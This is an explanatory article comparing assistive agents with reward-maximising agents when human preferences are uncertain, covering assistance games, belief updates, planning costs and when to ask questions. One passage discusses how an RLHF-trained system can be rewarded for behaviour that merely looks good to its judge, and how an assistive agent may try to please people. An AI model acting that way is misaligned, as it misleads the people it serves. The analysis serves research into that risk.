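# Assistive agents and reward-maximising agents: how they behave when human preferences are uncertain

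## Two kinds of agent that do not know what people want

An AI system that works for a person rarely has a complete statement of what that person wants. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act in ways that bring numerical rewards, offers two ways to build a system that can act without one. A *reward-maximising agent* first infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from evidence about the person. It then stops learning about the reward and maximises the score. An *assistive agent* tries to maximise the person's true reward, which it cannot observe, and keeps learning about that reward while it acts.

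A simple cooking task can show the difference between the two kinds of agent. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), a person and a robot make one meal together. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and the person cannot tell it. This restriction mimics the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At each step, each of them adds one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

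Suppose the robot has added meat and the person has added bread. Both recipes need these ingredients. The sandwich now needs one more unit of bread. The soup needs two units of tomatoes, and a second unit of bread would ruin it. The robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the person wants the sandwich. A reward-maximising agent that stopped learning at this point adds the bread, which spoils the meal four times in ten. An assistive agent can wait for the person to act, which takes longer but gives her the right meal. If she adds bread, the sandwich is finished. If she adds tomatoes, the robot adds the second unit and finishes the soup.

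### The kitchen as a decision problem

The *state* of the kitchen is the count of each ingredient on the counter. An *action* is a move available to the agent, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The reward function assigns a number to what happens. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The states, actions, reward function, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

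Whether the assistive robot should wait depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the robot and the person take turns, it is the robot's turn, and the person reliably picks an ingredient she needs. If the robot chooses bread now, the expected reward is 0.6. If it waits, the expected reward is 0.6γ + 0.4γ², because she can finish the sandwich on her own turn, while the soup needs a portion of tomatoes from her and then one from the robot. With γ at 0.9, that is about 0.86. Waiting is better until γ drops below roughly 0.69, at which point the robot should choose bread immediately. The agent that has stopped learning gains nothing by waiting at any γ, because its estimates stay fixed at 0.6 for a sandwich and 0.4 for soup.

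An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state. The robot does not, because the recipe is part of the state and only the person knows it. A problem with a hidden component like this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the simplest version of the kitchen, the person is part of the robot's environment, and her visible behaviour depends on something hidden. The unknown quantities that determine what she wants are called *reward parameters*, written θ, and here θ has two possible values. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over those values. Beliefs are useful because the best policy for a POMDP needs nothing from the history of the interaction beyond what the belief already contains, a classic result cited in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021).

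Beliefs change by *Bayes' rule*:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a person with θ would act as she did

(The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one.) The 60 per cent above comes from this rule. One of the simulated people in Malik and colleagues picks her first ingredient as if the robot were not there. If she wants soup, she takes bread, meat or tomatoes with probability 1/3 each, and if she wants a sandwich, she takes bread or meat with probability 1/2 each. The robot starts from even odds and sees her take bread. It multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 for the sandwich and 1/2 by 1/3 for the soup, which gives 1/4 and 1/6, or 60 and 40 per cent after rescaling. If she had taken tomatoes, the robot would have known that she wanted soup.

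Everything in that sum rests on the figures of 1/2 and 1/3. They make up the *human model*, the agent's assumption about how a person with given preferences acts. The commonest human model allows for mistakes. It treats the person as noisily rational, or *Boltzmann-rational*: she tends to choose good actions, and the worse an action is for her, the less often she takes it. In symbols,

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

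where Q(s, a; θ) is the value, to someone with preferences θ, of taking action a in state s and carrying on well from there. The number β sets how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best action.

If the person at the counter with one meat and one bread chooses only between bread and tomatoes, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, she picks correctly 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time with β = 5. When she adds tomatoes, a robot that assumes β = 5 raises the probability it gives to soup from 40 per cent to 99 per cent. A robot that sees the same choice but assumes β = 1 raises it only to 64 per cent.

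### Inferring a reward, then maximising it

On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, whose research compares the two designs, gave the usual reason for inferring a reward instead of having a programmer write one. A reinforcement learner treats its reward function as defining the best behaviour in every circumstance that could arise, and no designer has checked every circumstance. Programs have repeatedly scored highly in ways their designers neither foresaw nor wanted. Inferring the reward from evidence people give about particular situations requires less of the designer, and two ways of collecting that evidence have dominated.

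*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described it as the reverse of planning, which takes a reward function and returns a course of action. In the Bayesian version, the algorithm applies the update above to every step of an observed sequence and outputs a belief over θ instead of a single best guess. Malik and colleagues point to two assumptions in the standard method: the robot only watches, and the person acts as an expert working alone, without considering that the robot has something to learn.

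*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's look back at a project on assistance that began in 2017, describes a more basic difficulty, which is that behaviour alone does not determine a reward. Someone who always adds bread may want sandwiches, or may add bread out of habit whatever she wants, and any mixture of preference and habit fits the record equally well. Early IRL got round this by assuming perfect rationality. But people are not perfectly rational, and the list of candidate rewards almost certainly leaves out the true one, so the field settled on the Boltzmann model. This model makes the inference possible, but people may not behave as it assumes.

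The other method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses people's judgments. People compare two samples of behaviour, such as two videos of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and mark the better one. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these judgments, and then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to score well on the reward model. The person in the kitchen, who cannot name her recipe, could still point to whichever she prefers of a plate and a bowl.

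Both routes lead to the same second stage. Shah described a system with two separate modules, one that works out what people want and another that acts on the answer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of this arrangement, with a learning phase and a deployment phase. A person likes paperclips with weight θ and staples with weight 1 − θ, where θ lies anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that people with θ below 1/3 make two staples, and that the robot sees her do this. Its belief about θ is then spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples have an expected value of 75, while 50 of each item have a value of 50, so the robot makes staples.

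Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the person has left and no further evidence can arrive, the robot's best policy is to maximise reward as if θ were equal to its mean. Any loss from the reward-maximising design therefore comes from stopping learning while there was still something to find out, not from maximising a guess afterwards.

Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP that people collect their training data, "hit stop" and run a final test only in academic settings; in practice, developers keep adjusting a deployed model as data comes in and their goals change. This retraining does not make a reward-maximising agent assistive. The new reward function comes from outside, and the agent's current objective gives it no reason to leave room for the next correction or to help people make one.

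### From hidden goals to robots and coffee

The assistive design is older than RLHF. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) proposed an "assistant POMDP" in which the hidden part of the state is the user's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli) then named these problems *hidden-goal MDPs*. The clearest statement is the long journal version of the 2007 paper, published under the same title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). At the start of an episode, a user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. The user and the assistant take turns acting, the assistant may always do nothing, and all rewards reflect the user's point of view.

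These assistants were designed for practical use. One of them predicted which folder a user was heading for and offered shortcuts to it. Fern and colleagues proved that, even when actions have fully predictable effects, finding the best assistant policy is as hard as a large class of problems (PSPACE) for which nobody knows an efficient general method, so they relied on approximations. They also treated the user's policy as a fixed function of the current state and the goal, which need not be optimal. The user's actions therefore give evidence about the goal, but the user never chooses them for that purpose.

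In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats the person as a second player. The person and the robot share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, and each takes the other into account when choosing actions. Researchers now call any game with this structure an *assistance game*. Fixing the person's policy reduces the game to a single-agent problem, the *assistance POMDP*, which is close to what Fern and colleagues had studied.

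The 2016 paper begins its case against plain IRL with an example about coffee. A person's behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that she wants coffee, and a robot that inferred her reward function and adopted it as its own would want coffee too. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink from the cup, when it should have made coffee while she washed her face. The remedy is to give the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, which it can serve better as it learns what that reward is.

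The example separates the two designs less than it may seem to, because a reward-maximising agent can infer the reward "she has coffee" and maximise that. Hadfield-Menell himself called the correction minor. A stronger objection is that IRL treats the person's behaviour as if she did not know the robot was watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans, and the robot might ask what a button does. None of this fits IRL, which also assumes that the robot only observes.

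According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, by 2022 the industry default was instead to train a reward model on human preferences and run reinforcement learning against it. In this approach, no person acts alongside the system, and people's uncertainty about their own preferences is not explicitly modelled. The author attributes this to the difficulty of applying assistance games to large models and complicated settings, and adds that the formalism was not very fruitful as theory either.

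That is one participant's view, and later work bears on the first half of it. Earlier assistance games were set in small grid worlds, where the goal might be to collect lemons or gemstones, and θ had around ten possible values or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the approach to a building game in which θ has about 10^400 possible values. Theoretical work has also continued. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the 2016 structure almost unchanged, with a robot that updates its belief after each human action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has the person and the robot play over many rounds and lets the person's preferences change between rounds.

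### What each design maximises

Despite their names, both agents are maximisers. The reward-maximising agent maximises a function that it fixed when it stopped learning, whereas the assistive agent maximises the expected value of the person's true reward under a belief that it will revise as it gets more evidence. The assistive agent also plans for those revisions, which is why adding nothing to the pot could be its best move. Uncertainty alone does not distinguish the designs, since the robot that made ninety staples was still unsure about θ but had no further use for the answer. If the agent's model of the person is correct, the option of learning more cannot lower the reward it expects to obtain for her.

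Other writers use the word "assistive" more broadly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes the classic assistive agent as one that infers a person's intention and then selects actions to help, which covers both designs. The paper proposes an agent that fits neither design. It skips the inference and maximises the influence that the person's own actions have on what happens, a quantity known as *empowerment*.

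An agent's objective also determines whether it can gain by misleading people. An RLHF-trained system is scored by a prediction of human approval, so behaviour that merely looks good to the person judging scores as well as behaviour that is good. *AssistanceZero* argues that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because performance depends on the hidden true reward and not on the feedback. This is true of the objective as written, but a working agent never sees the true reward. It has only a belief about that reward, inferred from human actions using a model of human behaviour. If that model treats pleased people as well served, the assistive agent will also try to please them.

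## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both agents the same problem. If the assistive agent also has a better model of the person, or more chances to watch her, its score reflects those advantages as well as its design. The simplest remedy is to define one problem, solve it as it stands to get the assistive agent, and then solve it again with late learning banned to get the reward-maximising agent.

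### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight ingredients:

- S, the set of world states, which both players see.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the agent. In the kitchen each set has four members: bread, meat, tomatoes and nothing.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the two players take those actions.
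- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, here the two recipes.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀(s, θ), the prior, from which chance draws the starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

Both players know the prior over θ, but only the person sees the value drawn, which stays the same until the game ends. At each step both players act, see what the other did and collect the shared reward. In the 2016 game both choose at once, whereas Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the person move first, so the agent sees her action before it picks its own. An agent that moves second has one more piece of evidence, so a fair comparison uses the same order of moves for both designs.

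The person's policy π_H can depend on θ. The agent's policy π_R can depend only on the history h_t, meaning every state and action up to step t. A pair of policies has the score

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

where the expectation covers the draw of θ and the starting state and any randomness in the policies and the world. No term in this score rewards teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach, and the agent a reason to learn, only because they share R.

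Fixing π_H gives the assistance POMDP, whose state is the pair (s, θ). In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues credit this equivalence to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which compares the two designs directly. Fern and colleagues describe the same problem as a set of ordinary MDPs with identical states, one for each goal, where the assistant is in one of them but cannot observe which.

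A person trying to teach will consider what the agent already believes, so the fixed policy π_H must take that belief as an input. This is no problem in principle, because the belief follows from a history that both players have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the person considers only the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form, but that paper's corollary concerns policies that depend on the state and the agent's belief, so the simplification may exclude some of the best teaching.

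Holding the person's policy fixed also makes the comparison clean. The alternative, computing the best pair of policies for each design, assumes that the person and agent can agree on a joint plan before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality". It would also leave unclear whether a higher score came from the agent's learning or from the person's better teaching.

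### The same game with learning cut short

The reward-maximising agent plays this game under one restriction: after some step k, it can no longer update its belief about what the person wants. It gathers evidence up to step k, then acts on the belief it held at that point, b_k. It can still look at the counter to check whether the bread is there, but it cannot treat the bread as evidence that the person wants a sandwich.

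The paperclip example had this two-phase form, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present as a model of *apprenticeship learning*. Their definition lets both players act during the learning phase, but the robot only watches during that phase in the paperclip example. The same is true in a second example, where a person steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. The outcome of a comparison can depend on whether an agent may do useful work while it is still learning, as a worked example below shows.

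The 2016 result about maximising reward at the mean θ is a special case of a more general one: once the person has left, the agent's best policy is to maximise the *mean reward* under its final belief,

R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b_k(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

The proof takes one line. With nobody else acting, neither the agent's policy nor the world's transitions depend on θ, so the agent passes through the same states, with the same probabilities, whatever θ is. For any policy π, therefore,

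E_θ[ E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_t; θ) ] ] = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · R̄(s_t, a_t) ]

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The left side is the true reward that π can expect. The right side is what π would earn in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is R̄. The policy that maximises one maximises the other, so the agent can throw away its belief, keep R̄ and lose nothing.

The mean reward equals the reward at the mean θ when the reward is linear in θ, as it is for paperclips and staples. This doesn't hold in the kitchen example, where no recipe lies halfway between a sandwich and a soup. The mean reward can still be calculated there. If the probability that the person wants a sandwich is 60 per cent, a finished sandwich has a mean reward of 0.6 and a finished soup has 0.4.

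The proof also assumes that the person has left. If she stays at the counter, her actions and the states the agent passes through both depend on θ, and the equation no longer holds. A designer can still build an agent that maximises R̄ with the person present, but maximising R̄ may no longer be the best the agent could do.

### Why the assistive optimum is never lower

Let Π be the set of all policies the agent could follow, where a policy is any rule that maps histories to actions. Let Π₂ be the set of two-phase policies. At a step t after k, an agent following a two-phase policy computes b_k from the history up to k, then chooses an action using b_k and the current state. The history h_t contains all of this information, so a two-phase policy also maps histories to actions and belongs to Π, although it ignores most of what happened after k.

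The person's policy is the same in both cases, so a given two-phase policy earns the same J whether a reward-maximising or an assistive agent follows it. The maximum over a set cannot be smaller than the maximum over one of its subsets:

max over Π of J ≥ max over Π₂ of J

If it were best to freeze the belief at step k, the optimal assistive policy would act exactly as if the belief were frozen.

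The argument is short because it assumes a lot. First, J has to be the real score, computed with the true prior and a correct human model. An agent with a wrong model maximises some other quantity, and the inequality need not hold for the score it gets in practice. Second, the agent has to find the maximum exactly. Third, the person has to treat both agents alike. She may not, since someone who knows that a machine will stop taking input in ten minutes might demonstrate more carefully until then. The inequality still holds if person and agent play the best possible pair of policies in each case, because any pair available under the restriction is also available without it. It can fail if she simply responds worse to the assistive agent.

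Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), prove a similar result for games in which each player sees only part of the situation. Giving the players more informative observations never lowers the payoff of their best joint play, again because a well-informed player can imitate a poorly informed one by adding noise to what it sees. An agent that has stopped learning is an extreme case of a poorly informed player, because its observations after step k carry no information about θ. The theorem requires that the noise not carry one player's private information to the other, since such noise could be more useful than the clean signal.

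The same authors say Shah and colleagues argue that assistance is superior because it combines reward learning and control in a single policy, from which teaching and active learning can emerge. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit the 2020 paper with showing that an assistive agent can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. The inclusion argument alone shows only that the assistive agent can do at least as well. To do better, the agent needs evidence that arrives after step k and changes what it should do.

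### When the two designs tie

The designs tie whenever some two-phase policy is already optimal. The simplest case is the apprentice working alone, who will get no more evidence. They also tie if the belief at step k is already certain, or if the remaining evidence would not change any choice. For example, both recipes need one meat and one bread, so knowing the recipe does not affect whether to put those two on the counter. The evidence can also come too late to use, as in the problems that Fern and colleagues construct for their hardness proof, where the user's actions reveal almost nothing until the episode is over.

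Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse a game that shows where a difference comes from when there is one. The agent knows only the prior until a random time t, when the person announces her entire reward function. Nothing the agent does can bring the announcement forward or earn an early hint. Its expected total is then

E[ Σ_{i ≤ t} γ^i · R̄(s_i) ] + E[ γ^t · W(s_t) ]

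where W(s) is the average, over all the rewards she might announce, of what the best policy for that reward could still collect after leaving state s. The first term is mean reward, the quantity that a reward-maximising agent pursues. The second measures how well placed the agent is when it finally hears what she wants. Turner and colleagues compare this to an empty restaurant, which should get ready for the range of orders that customers are likely to place.

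As the expected time of the announcement approaches infinity, discounting shrinks the second term to zero, so maximising R̄ is optimal. Maximising R̄ before the announcement is also optimal if every state leaves the agent equally well placed to earn reward afterwards, because its earlier actions then don't affect the second term. But the agent must still update its belief when the announcement comes at time t, because an agent that kept its initial belief would act optimally until t and wrongly afterwards.

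### Choosing what to compare against

The size of the advantage depends heavily on which agent is used for comparison. Suppose a job has two steps, and the person wants either result A or result B, each with probability 1/2. Step 1 is the same for both results, but step 2 differs. The right version of step 2 gives a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives −6. The person arrives just as step 1 would be complete, and what she does then shows which result she wants.

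An agent that stopped learning before step 1 has to guess which finish she wants, so its expected reward is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−6) = 2. An assistive agent does step 1, watches her and then picks the right finish, so it gets a reward of 10, which is 8 more.

Most of that advantage of 8 comes from comparing assistance with an agent that stops learning just before the answer arrives. A designer who must keep learning and work separate could have the agent wait until the person appears, freeze its belief, and then do both steps. This agent always finishes correctly but one step late. If a one-step delay reduces the reward by a tenth, the agent gets 9, and the advantage of assistance falls to 1.

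Adding a neutral finish to the example, which gives a reward of 5 whichever result she wants, separates two more baselines. An agent that commits to its best single guess treats one result, say A, as certain. It compares 10 for finishing A with 5 for the neutral finish and chooses A, although the expected reward for A is actually 2. An agent that maximises mean reward under the same frozen belief calculates that A and B are each worth 2, so it takes the neutral finish.

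| Agent | What it does here | Expected reward | Advantage of full assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | Does step 1, then finishes for the guessed goal | 2 | 8 |
| Mean reward under a frozen belief | Does step 1, then takes the neutral finish | 5 | 5 |
| Active questioning, then action | Spends a step finding out, then does the job | 9 | 1 |
| Full assistance | Does step 1 while the answer is on its way, then finishes correctly | 10 | – |

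The third agent may choose what evidence to collect before it freezes. Here it waits for the person, but a question that took one step to ask and answer would also give 9. Its shortfall is 10(1 − γ), which is only 0.1 when γ is 0.99. When γ is below 0.5, waiting gives less than the neutral finish, so the mean-reward agent does better than the third agent.

The details of the example matter as much as γ. If the person shows her goal only by reacting to a half-finished job, the agent learns nothing by waiting, and the best reward-maximising agent that keeps learning and work separate scores 5. But if the rules let a reward-maximising agent work during its learning phase, it can do step 1, see what she wants, stop learning and finish the job, which earns the full 10. The assistive agent then has no advantage, because the example contains only one thing to learn. It would have an advantage again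 if the job had more steps, with something new to learn before each.

Even the ranking of the weaker baselines depends on whether the assistant's belief about the person's goal is accurate. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared two assistants in a game of doors, keys and gems. One drew a single goal at random from its belief and followed the best plan for it, while the other took the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When the most efficient plan for the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, the cost-minimising assistant was safer because it kept both goals reachable. But in one problem where the goal inference was inaccurate, the cost-minimising assistant failed, while the one that drew goals at random sometimes helped.

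Two experiments that look like tests of the two designs actually vary how the person teaches the robot, so neither shows what an agent loses when it stops updating its belief. Malik and colleagues compared CIRL with IRL in the kitchen, and found that the CIRL pair always made the right meal while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. But their IRL robot also solves a POMDP and keeps updating its belief while it cooks, so it is an assistive agent by the definitions used here. Only the person's behaviour differs. In the IRL condition she picks ingredients as if she were alone, whereas in the CIRL condition she picks them to inform a robot that assumes she is doing so. In the 2016 experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot stops learning halfway and then maximises reward in every condition, and only the style of the person's demonstration changes.

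### What it costs to find the best assistive policy

The inclusion argument guarantees that a good assistive policy exists, but finding it can take a lot of computation. An assistance game has two decision-makers with different information, which makes it a *decentralised* POMDP. The running time of general algorithms for such problems grows doubly exponentially with problem size, because each decision-maker must reason about everything the other may have seen.

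Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), showed how to turn problems of this kind into single-agent ones. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information all the players share, and who therefore gives each player a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know. Choosing prescriptions is an ordinary POMDP. In general its hidden state has to include every player's private history, but in an assistance game the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to show that the coordinator's POMDP needs just |S| × |Θ| hidden states, exponentially fewer than in the general case.

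The difficulty then moves to the coordinator's actions. At each step it picks one action for the robot and a complete rule for the person, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". There are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules, so the number of joint actions is

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

With four moves each and two recipes, this comes to 64. With ten recipes it passes four million.

Malik and colleagues remove the exponential factor by changing the *Bellman update*, the step in which a planner works out the value of a plan from the values of plans one step shorter. Planning runs backwards from the end of the game. By the time the planner considers a robot plan at some step, it has already fixed how the robot would respond to each thing the person might do next. The person knows θ, so the planner can work out what each of her actions is worth to her and pick the best one, without trying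 out whole rules. Let the plan σ begin with the robot action a_R and continue with the plan v(a_H) if she does a_H, and let s include θ. The new update is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

where α_σ(s) is the value of following σ from s.

In the example with one meat and one bread on the counter, the robot might plan to wait, then add tomatoes if the human adds tomatoes and nothing if she adds bread. Her best reply is then bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The planner finds this reply by comparing her four moves for each recipe, so it computes eight values instead of examining all 16 rules that assign a move to each recipe. With ten recipes, it computes 40 values instead of examining about a million rules. The planner then has to search over only the robot's own |A_R| actions.

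Malik and colleagues prove that the new update still finds the best policy, since the maximum never discards the person's best action. They also show that the update can be adapted to people who make mistakes by replacing the maximum with an average, weighted by the probability that the person takes each action. This works for Boltzmann-rational people and any others whose choices depend on how much each action is worth to them.

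In tests with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three. With four recipes, it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The new method solved three recipes in 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times as fast, and six in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients increased the solving time more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

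Removing that factor does not make assistance games easy. Lazarski and Finac note that planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it works with someone. Finding good joint policies is hard even in a game of single rounds, where the person sees θ and acts once, and then the assistant replies once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_A|^|A_H| pairs of policies in such a game, where A_A is the assistant's set of actions. With four actions each and ten possible preferences, that is about 268 million pairs. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair would earn over many rounds, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

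The problem is hard because both policies must be chosen together. If the person's policy is known, the single-round game is simple. For each thing she might do, the assistant updates its belief and picks the reply with the highest expected reward. The PSPACE result of Fern and colleagues shows that longer games remain hard even when her policy is known, so practical assistants rely on shortcuts.

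One common shortcut, called QMDP, scores each action as if the agent will know θ from the next step onwards. The cost-minimising assistant in the game of doors and keys used this shortcut. The assumption is usually too optimistic, and it gives the agent no reason to ask a question, since the agent expects to learn the answer anyway. Lazarski and Fisac identify games in which a two-player version of QMDP is exact, because each goal can have its own action and a single step then reveals the goal. QMDP is also exact in the two-step job above, since the person reveals her goal straight after step 1.

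Fern and colleagues examine another shortcut for assistants whose mistakes are harmless, such as one that offers a folder the user can ignore. The assistant eliminates the goals that the user's actions have ruled out, then offers whatever help she is most likely to accept, without planning ahead to gather information. Each rejected offer at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. The expected number of rejections therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, a measure of how uncertain the assistant is at the start. For 16 equally likely folders, the limit is four. Fern and colleagues also construct a game of this kind in which every policy averages at least half as many rejections as this limit, so no policy can offer a much better guarantee than the simple rule.

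The announcement game of Turner and colleagues becomes cheap under one extra assumption. If the person has the same probability p of announcing her reward at every step, the agent can find its best policy before the announcement by solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · (average over θ of the best value obtainable from s)

At p = 0, this is the problem the reward-maximising agent solves. As p rises, the agent gives more weight to staying useful for whatever the human turns out to want.

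In general, though, the assistive agent needs far more computation. It has to solve a POMDP, while the reward-maximising agent solves one MDP with reward R̄, for which efficient methods exist. The inequality between them assumes that both agents solve their problems exactly. An assistive agent that uses a crude approximation can score below a reward-maximising agent that uses an exact solution, so a fair test also has to give both the same time to plan.

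## When the agent asks, waits or starts on the work

An agent that is still learning has to decide at every step whether to act on what it knows or find out more first. Decision theory settles this by working out what an answer would be worth. The *value of information* is the reward the agent can expect if it learns something before choosing, minus the reward it can expect if it chooses now:

VoI = E_answer[ max over a of E[R(a) | answer] ] − max over a of E[R(a)]

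The agent should ask when this value is greater than the cost of the question.

### What an answer is worth

Take the last step of the two-step job, where the right finish gives 10 and the wrong one −6, and leave out the neutral finish for now. The agent gives the likelier result a probability p, which is at least 1/2. If it acts now, it finishes for that result and can expect 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. If it first gets a perfect answer, it always earns 10. The answer is therefore worth

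10 − (16p − 6) = 16(1 − p)

Here 16 is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong finish, and 1 − p is the chance that the agent was about to choose the wrong one. The answer is worth 8 at even odds, 6.4 when p is 0.6 and 0.8 when p is 0.95. If asking reduces the reward by 1, the question is worth asking only while p is below 15/16, or about 0.94.

An agent has less reason to ask when it has a safe fallback, such as the neutral finish, which gives 5 whichever result the person wants. At even odds, an agent that acts now can take the 5, so a perfect answer adds 5 instead of 8. Without an answer, the neutral finish is the best choice until p reaches 11/16. Above that, a perfect answer again adds 16(1 − p).

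If every goal calls for the same action, an answer has no value to the agent, however unsure it is about the goal. But the expected value of an answer is never negative, leaving aside the downsides of asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this for assistants built on language models, using a classic argument. Before the agent hears the answer, the beliefs it might end up with average out to its current belief. The expected reward of any fixed action therefore averages out to its current value too. An agent that can switch actions after hearing the answer does at least as well on average as one that cannot, and does better if different answers favour different actions.

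By the same argument, a reward-maximising agent stops asking questions once its belief is fixed. It would take the same action whatever the answer, so asking isn't worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward even slightly.

The proof assumes that the agent picks the best action after each answer. A language model can only draft a few candidates and choose among them, and if the drafts are poor it can lose most of the benefit of a good answer. Suppose each of K drafts has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible reward, and rewards span a range D. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the agent then falls short of the best by at most ε + (D − ε)δ^K on average. With D = 16, δ = 0.3 and ε = 0, this bound is 4.8 for one draft and about 0.4 for three.

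People also give wrong answers. Suppose the person names the right result with probability q, whichever result she wants. The agent's expected payoff is 16q − 6 if it follows her answer and 16p − 6 if it acts on its own belief. Her answer therefore adds 16(q − p) when q is greater than p, and otherwise adds nothing because the agent does at least as well without it. If q is 0.9 and asking reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should ask only when p is below about 84 per cent.

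Many systems use a simpler rule and ask the question that they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. The expected reduction, measured in entropy, is called *information gain*. This rule can produce useless questions. Suppose the robot in the kitchen gives the sandwich a probability of 60 per cent, and the person will fetch her own plate afterwards, with an equal chance of picking any of the eight in the stack. Learning which plate she will pick removes 3 bits of uncertainty and learning the recipe removes 0.97, so a robot that maximises information gain asks about the plate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the two rules coincide if the designer replaces the task reward with the logarithm of the agent's belief in the true goal. The agent then earns reward for being sure of the goal, even when that doesn't help anyone.

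A question can be relevant to the task and still confuse the person who has to answer it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that people often find a robot's most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. In one of their examples, a robot learning to put away dishes already knows from earlier answers where each dish goes. A person who sees only the next question cannot tell what the robot has learned, so she may correct a mistake it was not going to make. The formula can account for this burden, but somebody has to estimate how large it is.

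### Waiting and working instead of asking

The agent can often get the same answer by watching what the person does next, but this takes time. If each step of delay reduces the reward by a tenth, waiting in the example above lowers it by 1, so waiting is also worthwhile only while p is below 15/16. If the agent has useful work to do in the meantime, it loses nothing by watching.

In the kitchen example of Malik and colleagues, the robot can start work before it knows which meal the person wants. Suppose they take turns, she goes first, and she always picks an ingredient she still needs. If she starts with tomatoes, the robot knows immediately which meal she wants. Both recipes need bread and meat, so if she starts with one of those, the robot can safely add the other, and her next ingredient shows which meal it is. They finish the sandwich in three moves and the soup in four, as fast as if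 the robot had known the recipe from the start, so asking her first would only have taken up her time.

While the agent does work that every goal requires, the human's actions may show which goal she has. If the probability of this is r and asking carries a penalty of c, putting off the question reduces the expected penalty by rc. The agent asks only if it finishes the shared work and is still unsure. A building assistant in Minecraft can likewise dig a foundation before it knows what will be built on it.

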